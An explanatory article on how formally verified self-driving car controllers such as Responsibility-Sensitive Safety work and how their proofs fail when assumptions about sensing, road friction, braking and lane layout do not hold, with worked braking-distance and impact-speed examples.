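# How a Provably Safe Self-Driving Car Can Still Crash: Sensor Failure, Slippery Roads, Misread Road Layouts and Blocked Lanes

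## What does a proof of safe driving prove, and what does it assume?

In a self-driving car, or automated vehicle, computers detect what is on the road, choose a path and speed, and control the steering, brakes and motor. Developers mostly judge the car's safety by testing it on public roads and in simulation. Some researchers also write safety rules in mathematical form and prove that a car that obeys them never causes a collision. A verified controller is software that comes with such a proof. It either drives the car itself or checks ordinary driving software and can overrule it. The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017 by three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

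RSS is a mathematical model, so its results hold only if its assumptions do. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) write in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that if a model has a property, and the assumptions hold for the real machine in its real surroundings, then the real machine has the property too. When an assumption fails, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to that car on that road. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime checking, and found that researchers often underspecified the ones about sensing and perception.

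### Which part of the driving the proof covers

Engineers divide automated driving into three stages. Sensing turns camera, radar and other sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, for example, that a car is 40 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 25 metres per second. Planning uses that description to choose a manoeuvre. Acting turns that choice into steering angle and brake pressure.

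Most safety proofs, including RSS, are about planning. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain why in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Engineers can check sensing offline by recording drives, labelling what was really there and comparing that with what the system detected. Control theory, in their view, already handles acting well. Planning is harder to check because other drivers react to what the car does, and a recording cannot show how they would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. Proving safety through road testing is also impractical. They put the human record at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing that by driving would take roughly thirty billion miles, and the test would have to start again after a change to even one line of planning code.

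So the proof covers the steps from the sensing stage's description of the road to the command sent to the brakes. It assumes that the description is true and that the car carries out the command.

A related distinction is between functional and nominal safety. Functional safety is about whether the hardware and software work as built. A brake computer that freezes is a functional failure, and the car industry's standard for such failures is ISO 26262. Nominal safety is about whether the car's decisions are sound when everything works. If the computer works as built but pulls the car out in front of a lorry, the car is functionally safe but not nominally safe. RSS addresses only nominal safety. A newer standard, ISO 21448, also covers hazards that arise when no component is failing (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022, *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*).

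Some failures are hard to classify as either a component fault or a bad decision. When a car brakes on ice it hasn't detected and slides into the car ahead, no component has failed, and its decisions were sound according to its own calculations, but those calculations assumed more grip than the road had.

### What RSS promises

RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a collision. Picture a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway with vehicles on every side. If the neighbours decide to close in, it has nowhere to go, and the only way to rule out such a position is to stay in the car park. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for something narrower: the automated car should never *cause* a collision, and it should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, the obligation to act with reasonable care towards people one might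 harm, and boiled it down to five rules:

1. Keep far enough behind the car in front to stop in time if it brakes hard.
2. Do not cut in so close that another driver has no room to respond.
3. Having the right of way does not entitle a car to drive into someone who has failed to yield.
4. Where a building, a hill or a parked van hides part of the road, drive with care for what may be behind it.
5. If a car can avoid a crash without causing another one, it must.

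The fifth can override ordinary traffic rules. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car should swerve over the lane line if the next lane is free.

These rules work as a contract. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the safety proof assumes other road users follow them, and that a second argument has to show that the automated car follows them too. This contract makes a proof feasible because nobody has a usable model of the inner workings of every vehicle on a road. RSS instead treats each vehicle as a black box and constrains only how it moves.

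### The safe distance

The first rule is the one with the cleanest mathematics. Two cars drive one behind the other in a single lane, and neither reverses. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which the rear car can still avoid a collision if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at the worst moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive it as

d_min = max { 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) }

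where

- d_min is the safe distance, from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front car;
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake;
- a_max,accel is the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that delay;
- a_min,brake is the braking assumption, the weakest deceleration the rear car will achieve once it brakes;
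- a_max,brake is the strongest deceleration of the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels during the response time, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the required gap because the front car also needs room to stop.

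Comparing the two cars' stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot touch earlier, while both are still moving. To rule this out, the derivation also assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car (a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake). If the cars have equal speeds at some instant, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap only shrinks until both have stopped. Hasuo sorts the possible histories into four cases by which car is faster and when. In each case the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so if it is positive at both moments, it is positive throughout.

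Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens without that condition. Suppose a car that can brake at 0.8g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s²) is following a heavy lorry that can brake at only 0.5g, both at 25 m/s. The car takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 0.3g during that time. The lorry needs so much road to stop that the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car closes in by about 3.6 metres before it has slowed to the lorry's speed, so a car following more closely than that hits the lorry, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. Koopman and colleagues add a second expression for the smallest gap during braking and use whichever result is larger.

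### Why the proper response prevents a rear-end collision

RSS pairs the safe distance with a proper response, the behaviour it requires once the gap has become unsafe. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max,accel. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car with an unsafe gap must stay where it is.

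The proof covers a whole journey by induction. It divides the journey into stretches of time and shows that if a stretch begins with a safe gap, it contains no collision and leads to another safe moment.

The first stretch begins when the rear car sets off. It may set off only if the gap is safe, and it cannot have run into anybody from behind while standing still. If the gap is safe at some later moment and never becomes unsafe after that, there is no collision, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing. If the gap does become unsafe, the proper response begins at that instant, with the gap right at the safe distance. The formula for the safe distance covers this situation, in which the rear car has a response time and then brakes at the required rate, while the front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake. So the cars do not touch while the response lasts. The response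 ends when the gap becomes safe again or the rear car comes to a halt. In the first case a new stretch begins at once, and in the second it begins when the rear car is allowed to move off. The same argument applies to every new stretch, however many there are.

This scheme is attractive because the controller only has to check the current gap and the current speeds of the two cars. It doesn't have to predict what the front car will do in the next ten seconds, since the induction extends safety from each moment to the next.

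The proof also extends to many cars without much extra work. The automated car computes its proper response to each neighbour separately. Each response limits its acceleration, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If they had also required a front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, a car in a queue could be required to accelerate and brake at once, and the pairwise argument would fail.

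In practice, a checker often enforces the rule. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which an ordinary planner drives most of the time while a small decision module monitors the gap. When the gap drops below the safe distance, the module switches to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. It switches back once the gap is safe with some margin. The proof doesn't rely on the ordinary planner, so that planner can be a neural network that nobody can prove anything about.

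### A dry-road example

In this example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dry road. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, accelerates at 0.3g and brakes at 0.8g. The lead car brakes at 0.9g. These values are illustrative, not Mobileye's settings.

In the half second before it brakes, the rear car covers 12.5 m, plus 0.4 m because it is accelerating, and reaches 26.5 m/s. Braking from that speed at 0.8g takes another 44.6 m, for a total of 57.5 m. The front car, braking at 0.9g from 25 m/s, stops in 35.4 m. The difference, 22.1 m, is the safe distance.

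That is a gap of about nine tenths of a second, less than half of what learner drivers are taught to leave under the two-second rule. The formula gives such a short gap because two cars with similar brakes stop in similar distances, so most of the braking distance cancels out. But this also makes the result sensitive to errors, because the gap is a modest difference between two large numbers and an error in either one changes it by the same amount.

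The safe distance depends on how hard the front car brakes. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 0.9g, the safe distance grows to 26.3 m, and the car that kept 22.1 m was about four metres too close. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1g but that some on public roads probably can. New brakes, better tyres, low tyre pressure or a driver with strong legs can all make the front car brake harder, and the car behind has no way to measure this. If the front car stops instantly, the last term of the formula becomes zero and the safe distance is 57.5 m. Hasuo excludes this case with a joke about a comet striking the car ahead, but it could also happen if that car ran into a stationary lorry.

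A car that assumed the worst would be useless. With an unlimited a_max,brake, it would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were already standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that normal traffic could not flow that way. They see setting the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to do it.

The car's own braking figure is also a choice, and sources define it differently. Koopman and colleagues read a_min,brake as the least braking the car is capable of. Hasuo reads it as the hardest comfortable braking, and quotes example values of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, with a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s². Those values give a following distance of about 50 m for the same two cars. A car that plans on comfortable braking can brake harder in an emergency, while one that plans on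 0.8g has little braking left in reserve.

Mobileye's researchers foresaw that the parameters might change with the weather, and mention wet roads, ice and snow. But the formula takes the parameter values as inputs, so the right ones have to be found separately. This is relevant to an online dispute over whether RSS cars crash only when their sensors are wrong, because no ordinary sensor measures a_min,brake directly.

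### From one lane to a real road

RSS handles roads that bend and widen by using lane coordinates, which record how far along the lane a car is and how far across. Every lane then becomes a straight strip of constant width, and a car that follows a curve perfectly has no sideways motion in these coordinates. The conversion requires the lane's centre line and width, so a mistake in either affects every calculation that uses the converted positions.

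The model also defines a safe sideways distance. It must leave a small margin between two neighbouring cars even if they drift towards each other at a maximum sideways acceleration for the response time before both steer back. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways at once. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that were already side by side must stop drifting together, while a car that was already directly behind another must brake. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder.

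At junctions, RSS adds rules about priority. A car on the main road may continue as long as the car on the side road can still stop before entering the junction. If the other car is already in the junction, perhaps stuck there after its light turned red, a car with a green light must still avoid hitting it. These rules assume that the controller has correctly identified which route has priority and which route each car is following. When another car's route is unclear, RSS requires a response that is proper for every route that car might be following.

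### Two other routes to a proof

The original RSS proofs are pen-and-paper arguments, which can contain mistakes. Theorem proving replaces them with proofs that a computer checks step by step. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine decisions made at separate instants with continuous motion in between. A self-driving car is a hybrid system because its program sets an acceleration, the car moves for a fraction of a second according to the equations of motion, and then the program sets the acceleration again.

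The KeYmaera X case study on RSS models this cycle as a loop. On each pass the controller may choose any acceleration that RSS permits, so the proof covers every controller that stays within the rules rather than one particular program. The key to it is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no pass through the loop can make false. For two cars travelling in the same direction, it is that the rear car is behind the front car and that the point where it could stop lies no further along than the point where the front car could stop:

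x_r + v_r² / (2 a_min,brake) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

with x_r and x_f for the two positions. The prover confirms this with the parameters left as symbols, so the result does not depend on particular values. The case study also establishes the converse. Take any amount off the safe distance, however small, and the model contains a crash. RSS is therefore as permissive as it can be on its own assumptions, and it has no hidden margin to absorb an error in them.

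This route assumes a model of motion in which each chosen acceleration takes effect at once and the positions and speeds in the formulas are the true ones. The case study leaves out sideways motion. It also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations much harder to solve.

Theorem proving can also handle more complicated manoeuvres. In *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, Hasuo describes a car that has to cross two lanes of traffic and stop on the hard shoulder. An ordinary planner cuts in dangerously. With the original RSS rules as a checker, the car avoids the danger but never reaches the shoulder, so a proof that the car won't collide doesn't guarantee that it will get where it needs to go. Hasuo and his colleagues derived a longer rule that covers the whole manoeuvre, and with it the car brakes, merges behind another vehicle and reaches the shoulder.

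Reachability analysis computes the set of all states a system could reach, given everything that might happen, and checks that the set contains no collision. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) does this while the car is driving. At each step, the software computes every place that other road users could occupy if they did anything the traffic rules allow, and enlarges those regions to cover measurement error. It then checks the planned path. The car follows that path only while it also has a fail-safe path that avoids all the possibly occupied regions and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

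Pek ran more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series, as well as simulations with recorded traffic. Some of the planners were designed to ignore other road users, and the car still executed only safe paths. These results are good evidence that the layer can make up for a bad planner, but weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the traffic in many of the driving tests was simulated, and simulated pedestrians are easy to detect.

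Unlike RSS, which applies a formula derived in advance, this method works out what could happen in the actual scene and explicitly accounts for measurement error. The proof holds only if that error stays within the bounds the engineers set, other road users behave legally, and the car can drive the fail-safe path it has stored. Pek lists keeping that path drivable under disturbances as a subject for further work.

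Zhao and colleagues compare formal methods with simulation and road testing. They rate formal methods best for covering many scenarios and worst for the realism of their models. Both ratings result from using models simple enough to allow a proof about every case. Such models have to leave things out, and tire grip and sensing are easy to omit.

### How the industry states its assumptions

A standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addresses part of this problem. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS (IEEE, 2022). According to an overview that IEEE (2022) released shortly before, the standard names the quantities that need a limit in each of several common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction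 with a blocked view. For a vehicle ahead, the quantity is its maximum braking. For a vehicle behind, the quantities are its maximum acceleration, minimum braking and maximum response time.

The limits cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview shows the limits as symbols without figures, and regulators had supplied very few figures by then. One was a German rule that an automated car may assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², the value that raised the distance from 22.1 m to 26.3 m above.

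IEEE has since extended the standard with an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which adds lane-change situations and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May 2026 that the approved draft was on sale and the formal edition was due that summer. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating values for the limits. The working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, so companies that run or supply automated cars are helping to write these assumptions.

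The list concerns other road users and has no entry for how well the automated car's own tyres grip. IEEE also places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope, and says the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

Developers handle much of the remainder by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive. Hasuo describes it as the conditions under which the vehicle can take responsibility. A robotaxi on known routes can have a domain that covers its whole trip, whereas a privately owned car may drive itself only on motorways and need its owner to drive elsewhere. A narrow domain makes the assumptions easier to defend. For example, 0.8g is a reasonable braking figure for a car that never drives on wet roads.

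Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into small pieces, each with its own limits and its own proof, so that a car uses one set of numbers on dry, flat asphalt and another on an icy hill. The car can then drive much better than if it assumed the worst case everywhere. But each proof holds only for its own piece, so the uncertainty shifts to whether the car has correctly identified which piece it is in.

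The table matches the main assumptions to physical events that would break them. The entries on brakes and tyres draw on Koopman and colleagues.

| What the proof takes as given | Physical event that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The car brakes at a_min,brake or more | Rain, ice or gravel reduces grip; the brakes overheat or get wet; the tyres are worn; the road runs downhill or bends sharply |
| The car ahead brakes at a_max,brake or less | The car ahead has upgraded brakes or tyres, or hits something and stops dead |
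| Braking begins within the response time ρ | The computer recognises the danger late, or the brakes build up pressure slowly |
| The car gains speed no faster than a_max,accel before it braking begins | A steep descent adds to the pull of the motor |
| The measured gap and speeds are correct | Sensor noise, a knocked camera or heavy spray distorts the measurements |
| The controller has every relevant road user in its description of the scene | The sensing system misses a pedestrian in dark clothing or a trailer across the road |
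| Lane coordinates match the real lanes | Roadworks have moved the lanes, snow covers the markings, or the stored map is out of date |
| The controller knows who has priority | A traffic light has lost power, or a police officer is directing traffic by hand |
| Other road users keep to the rules | A driver runs a red light, or the car ahead rolls backwards on a hill |
| The car can stay on a route meant for its direction of travel | A fallen tree or a parked lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is over the centre line |
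| Hardware and software work as built | A brake line leaks, or a processor fails |
| The car is inside its operational design domain | Fog or snow arrives in the middle of a trip |

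## How much does a wrong friction value change the braking distance?

Braking slows a car through friction between the tyres and the road. The maximum friction depends mostly on the road surface and whatever is lying on it, and braking harder cannot raise it. If the assumed deceleration is higher than this friction allows, the controller leaves the car too little room to stop.

### Braking distance on a level road

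The friction coefficient, written μ (mu), is the ratio of the greatest grip force to the load on the tyres. On a level road the load is the car's weight, m g, so the greatest braking force is μ m g. Dividing by the mass gives the greatest deceleration, μ g. A car that brakes steadily at that rate from speed v stops in

d = v² / (2 μ g)

At 25 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.8, the braking distance is 39.8 m. It doubles if the friction is halved and quadruples if the speed is doubled. At 25 m/s, a response time of half a second adds 12.5 m on any surface.

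The formula treats μ as constant throughout the stop. That is about right for dry asphalt, where maximum grip hardly changes with speed, according to *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* (Lex, 2015). The US National Academies explain that on wet roads the adhesion between rubber and road weakens as a car goes faster, and that above 90 km/h the road's coarse texture accounts for over 90 percent of the friction. A wet road that has lost its coarse texture can therefore grip well enough in slow traffic but poorly at motorway speed.

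Grip also depends on whether the wheels are still turning. *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance*, a review for Highways England by Bullas, Andriejauskas and colleagues (2020), puts peak grip at about 15 to 25 percent slip, meaning that the tyre turns that much more slowly than it would if rolling freely. A locked, sliding wheel grips less, so anti-lock brakes are designed to keep the wheels near the peak. For ice, HPWizard's online compilation *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients* gives a friction coefficient of 0.10 at the peak and 0.07 for sliding. The braking distances from 25 m/s are then 319 m and 455 m.

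### Slopes and bends

On a downhill slope at angle θ (theta), gravity pulls the car forwards and also presses it a little less firmly onto the road. The greatest deceleration becomes

a = g (μ cos θ − sin θ)

At 25 m/s on dry asphalt, a 6 percent downhill slope increases the braking distance only from 40 m to 43 m. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same slope increases it from 319 m to about 800 m, because gravity cancels more than half of the braking force. On a 10 percent downhill slope with the same ice, full braking only balances gravity, so the car doesn't slow down.

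Bends use up grip too. A car going round a bend of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and the tyres have to supply it from the same limited force that they use for braking. Engineers draw this limit as a friction circle. Its radius is the total grip, and the braking and cornering forces together must stay inside it. On a flat bend the deceleration left for braking is

a = √( (μ g)² − (v²/R)² )

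A car taking a bend of 250 m radius at 25 m/s needs about 0.25g of sideways acceleration. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it can still brake at 0.76g. With 0.3, it can brake at only 0.16g, about half of what it could manage on a straight road. Below about 0.25, it can't follow the bend even without braking. These figures use the friction circle, which is an idealisation. Bullas and colleagues note that every combination of road, tyre and braking system has a limit of its own shape.

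### How slippery real roads are

Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, measured friction by making 2,080 emergency stops at 32 places in and around Berlin, in all sorts of weather. Each time, they braked hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system and divided the measured deceleration by g.

On dry asphalt, the values ranged from 0.66 to 1.05. Both ends of that range cause problems for a safety proof. At the low end, a car that assumes it can brake at 0.8g is wrong on some dry roads. At the high end, a car can brake at 10.3 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that the German rule lets an automated car assume for the vehicle in front.

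Wear can also reduce grip on a road that looks dry. The Swedish road research institute VTI reports in *The risk of road accidents increases* (2023) that polished asphalt, a known problem at roundabouts and traffic lights, has begun to appear in unexpected places. Studded winter tyres used to roughen the surface, but that effect has weakened or disappeared. Most of the roads in VTI's pilot study had stretches with poorer friction.

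Sources disagree somewhat on friction values for wet asphalt. Müller and Müller's values stay at 0.5 or above on dry, moist and wet roads, while *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) quotes a range of 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt. *muSync-GS* (2026), which describes a way to generate driving videos with realistic weather, uses 0.34 for a flooded road and cites 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow.

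Navin, Macnabb and Nicolletti (1996), in *Vehicle Traction Experiments on Snow and Ice*, tested an ordinary car at −6 °C and found average braking coefficients of 0.35 on packed snow and 0.09 on bare ice. Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values*, used a trailer to measure friction on test tracks in northern Sweden and found values of 0.28 to 0.44 on snow. That snow was harder than the snow on most roads, so ordinary road snow is probably more slippery. On ice they measured 0.05 to 0.45, depending on the weather and how they had roughened the surface.

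| Surface | Friction coefficient | Braking distance from 25 m/s, level road |
|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | 30–48 m |
| Dry cobblestones | 0.53–0.85 | 37–60 m |
| Wet asphalt (quoted range) | 0.4–0.5 | 64–80 m |
| Flooded road (model value) | 0.34 | 94 m |
| Packed snow, ordinary car | 0.35 | 91 m |
| New snow | 0.20–0.25 | 127–159 m |
| Bare ice, ordinary car | 0.09 | 354 m |
| Prepared ice tracks, trailer readings | 0.05–0.45 | 71–637 m |

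The last row shows why "icy" is not much use as an input to a proof. The best ice in that row grips like wet asphalt, while a car on the worst ice needs nine times as much road to stop. An error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient also changes the braking distance far more on ice than on a dry road. Lowering the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.75 adds less than 3 m, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 adds more than 300 m.

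A wrong value can also be a design decision. The object detection service in the 2025 paper calculates braking distances with a fixed friction coefficient of 0.6 because the weather was mostly dry during its tests in Aveiro, Portugal. That value is cautious for dry asphalt, but on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.45, a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s would need 71 m to stop, while the service would calculate 53 m.

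### How fast the car is going when it hits something

Suppose a lorry has broken down across the lane, and the controller starts braking at the last distance from which it believes the car can stop. That distance is v²/(2 μ_assumed g). But the car actually slows at μ_true g. Over any distance D, steady braking at a rate a reduces the square of the speed by 2aD, so by the time the car reaches the lorry, v² has fallen by the fraction μ_true/μ_assumed. The speed at impact is

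v_impact = v × √(1 − μ_true / μ_assumed)

The response time doesn't affect the error in braking distance, provided the controller allowed for it correctly, because the car starts to brake only after that time has passed. The table shows what happens at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the controller assumes a friction coefficient of 0.80.

| True friction coefficient | Distance needed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
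| 0.79 | 40.3 m | 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) |
| 0.72 | 44.2 m | 7.9 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 0.60 | 53.1 m | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) |
| 0.50 | 63.7 m | 15.3 m/s (55 km/h) |
| 0.30 | 106 m | 19.8 m/s (71 km/h) |
| 0.10 | 319 m | 23.4 m/s (84 km/h) |

Small errors in the friction value can have a large effect on impact speed. When the true value is 0.72, a tenth lower than the controller assumes, the car needs only 4.4 m more to stop, yet it hits the lorry at nearly a third of its original speed. Each metre of braking removes the same amount of kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed. The car therefore loses little speed per metre at the start of a stop and much more near the end, so a car that runs out of road a few metres early misses the part where it would have slowed most.

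The impacts look milder when measured by energy. At a friction value of 0.72, the car hits with 10 percent of its original kinetic energy, which would damage the car and might hurt someone. At 0.30 it hits with 62.5 percent, which isn't much different from not having braked.

The formula describes a car that plans to use all the grip it estimates it has. A car that plans on comfortable braking, as in Hasuo's reading of the braking assumption, tolerates a wrong friction value better. Braking at 4 m/s², for example, needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.41. A car that starts braking early enough to stop at that rate will stop in time on dry roads and most wet ones, even without a friction estimate, but it will still hit the lorry on packed snow or ice.

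### When two cars have different grip

A wrong friction value matters less when the car ahead is moving, if the error affects both cars equally. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s on the same surface, both brake as hard as the surface allows, and the rear car holds its speed during a half-second response time. Their braking distances are equal and cancel out, so the rear car needs a gap of 12.5 m on both ice and dry asphalt.

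The danger comes when the two cars have different grip. The rear car must avoid overestimating the friction of its own tyres. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that it must also avoid underestimating the front car's friction, because a front car with more grip than expected stops sooner. One cautious friction value for the road therefore cannot cover both cars. If friction could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the rear car has to assume 0.1 for itself and 0.9 for the car ahead.

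Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a half-second response time during which the rear car accelerates at 0.3g. The table below gives some of their results, rounded to the nearest metre. Each column assumes a different minimum braking rate for the rear car, and each row a different maximum braking rate for the front car. The bottom row sets no limit on the front car's braking, which means the car could stop instantly.

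| Front car's braking | Rear car: at least 0.05g | at least 0.1g | at least 0.3g | at least 0.4g | at least 0.6g | at least 1g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3g | 621 m | 264 m | 26 m | 5 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| up to 0.6g | 674 m | 317 m | 79 m | 49 m | 19 m | 4 m |
| up to 1g | 695 m | 338 m | 100 m | 70 m | 41 m | 17 m |
| no limit | 727 m | 370 m | 132 m | 102 m | 72 m | 49 m |

A car on ice behind a car on a good surface needs a gap of 695 m. Most of that comes from not knowing how bad the ice is. If the rear car could be sure of braking at 0.1g rather than 0.05g, it would need about half the gap. At least on slippery roads, the front car's grip affects the gap much less than the rear car's, so the rear car's grip is usually more important to get right.

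Two cars in the same lane can differ this much in grip because braking depends on the narrow strips of road that the tyres touch. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a snowy lane with two cleared wheel tracks. The front car brakes hard in the cleared tracks, while the car behind is slightly to one side and has its tyres on ice. Even an accurate weather report or average friction value for that kilometre of road would not show this difference.

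The left and right wheels of a car can also have different grip. Granlund (2013), in *Road Construction and Maintenance*, warns that patches of repaired asphalt can cause this. The car then loses some braking force, and the stronger force on one side tends to turn the car. Steering to correct the turn uses up more grip.

### When friction changes during the stop

The proof assumes that the car can brake at a_min,brake until it stops. Koopman and colleagues list things that could make this impossible partway through a manoeuvre, including a road that suddenly ices over, a puddle that splashes the brake discs and a lorry that sheds a load of slime eels, which has happened.

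Braking depends on the average friction over the whole path, because the energy the tyres remove is the braking force added up over distance. Suppose a car starts to brake from 25 m/s when it is 39.8 m from an obstacle, which is exactly enough distance to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.8, but 10 m of that path is ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The car reaches the obstacle at 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h. This speed is the same whether the ice is at the beginning or the end of the path. But if the ice is at the end, the car's measured deceleration matches the assumption for most of the stop, and by the time the controller could detect a problem, there is no room left to correct for it.

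Koopman and colleagues' worst case is a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down through the ice and up the far side. The rear car, which has left a generous gap, starts down the slope on dry road, meets the ice halfway and slides to the bottom. The front car then slides backwards down the far side and hits it. No gap computed from dry-road braking would have been enough. They admit this sounds extreme, but point out that cars and lorries do sometimes slide backwards down icy hills.

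### When the rear car brakes better

The proof can also fail when the rear car brakes better than the front car because it has more grip. If the front car is on ice and the rear car is on gritted asphalt, the two can collide while both are still moving, even though their computed stopping points are safe, as in the previous section's example of a car behind a lorry.

Koopman and colleagues therefore calculate the gap at the moment when the two speeds become equal, since that is when it is smallest. At the end of the response time, the rear car is closing in at

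u = v_r − v_f + (a_max,accel + a_max,brake) ρ

From then on it brakes harder than the front car and gradually loses that closing speed. Their equations for this case simplify to

d_mid = (v_r − v_f) ρ + ½ (a_max,accel + a_max,brake) ρ² + u² / (2 (a_min,brake − a_max,brake))

The first two terms give the gap lost during the response time, and the last gives the gap lost while the rear car loses its extra speed. The expression applies only if u is positive and the rear car brakes harder than the front car. The safe distance is then the larger of d_mid and the result of the original formula. In the lorry example, the gap shrinks by 1.0 m during the response time and by 2.6 m after it, which gives the 3.6 m quoted there.

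*Vision Zero* (2019), by Mobileye's researchers, fixes the same problem in a more general way. It defines a distance as safe only if both cars, each following a specified braking pattern, come to a full stop without colliding at any point during or at the end of the stop.

This correction matters more for the logic of the proof than for everyday risk. In Koopman and colleagues' full table, the corrected expression gives distances that are all under 9 m. A car at 25 m/s covers 9 m in about a third of a second, so these gaps are already shorter than a sensible following distance. By contrast, overestimating the rear car's grip can make its braking distance hundreds of metres longer than calculated.

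### Brakes, tyres and load

Friction limits how hard the tyres can slow the car, but the brakes may not be able to reach that limit. Brakes that overheat on a long descent lose force, which engineers call fade, and Koopman and colleagues also list wet or worn brakes and damaged actuators. The impact formula still works if decelerations replace the friction coefficients. A car that plans on 0.8g and gets 0.6g from its hot brakes hits a stationary obstacle at 12.5 m/s. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same fade would make no difference, because the tyres would reach their limit first. A stop on a slippery road therefore can't show whether the brakes are strong enough for a dry road.

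Load can also change the braking distance. The car's mass cancels out of the braking formula only while friction is the limit. If the brakes are the limit, a car that weighs 20 percent more decelerates about 17 percent less. According to Lex, the friction coefficient also falls as the load on a tyre rises, although Hjort and colleagues found very little effect on snow and ice when they raised or lowered the wheel load by half. Heavy vehicles do worse in practice. Navin and colleagues measured a coefficient of 0.23 for a lorry on packed snow and 0.35 for the car, so from 25 m/s the lorry would need 139 m to stop and the car 91 m.

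Worn tyres have shallower grooves that drain less water, so a worn tyre may be fine on a dry road but dangerous in heavy rain. Grip also depends on the type of tyre. In Hjort and colleagues' tests, studded tyres generally gripped ice better than the other winter tyres, and snow about equally well. A friction coefficient therefore describes a particular tyre on a particular surface, and a value measured by one car may be wrong for the next.

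In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues expect mechanical faults to be rarer in automated vehicles, because their operators can plan maintenance and detect deviations early. That is plausible for worn pads and tyres, but planned maintenance and early detection don't help when water splashes onto the brake disc.

### Why not assume ice everywhere?

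The simplest way to keep the proof valid is to have the controller always plan for a friction coefficient of 0.1, which covers rain, snow and most ice. But to keep the planned braking distance at 39.8 m, which is what a car needs at 90 km/h on dry asphalt, the car would have to drive at 32 km/h, even on a dry motorway.

Keeping its speed and leaving a longer gap would be no better. If every car in a lane left 695 m at 25 m/s, the lane would carry about 130 cars an hour. With the 22.1 m gap from the dry-road example, it would carry about 3,300. Human drivers would also move into a gap that long, and each time, RSS would require the automated car to brake until it had reopened the gap. Koopman and colleagues describe such a car as perhaps safe but "quite annoying on the road".

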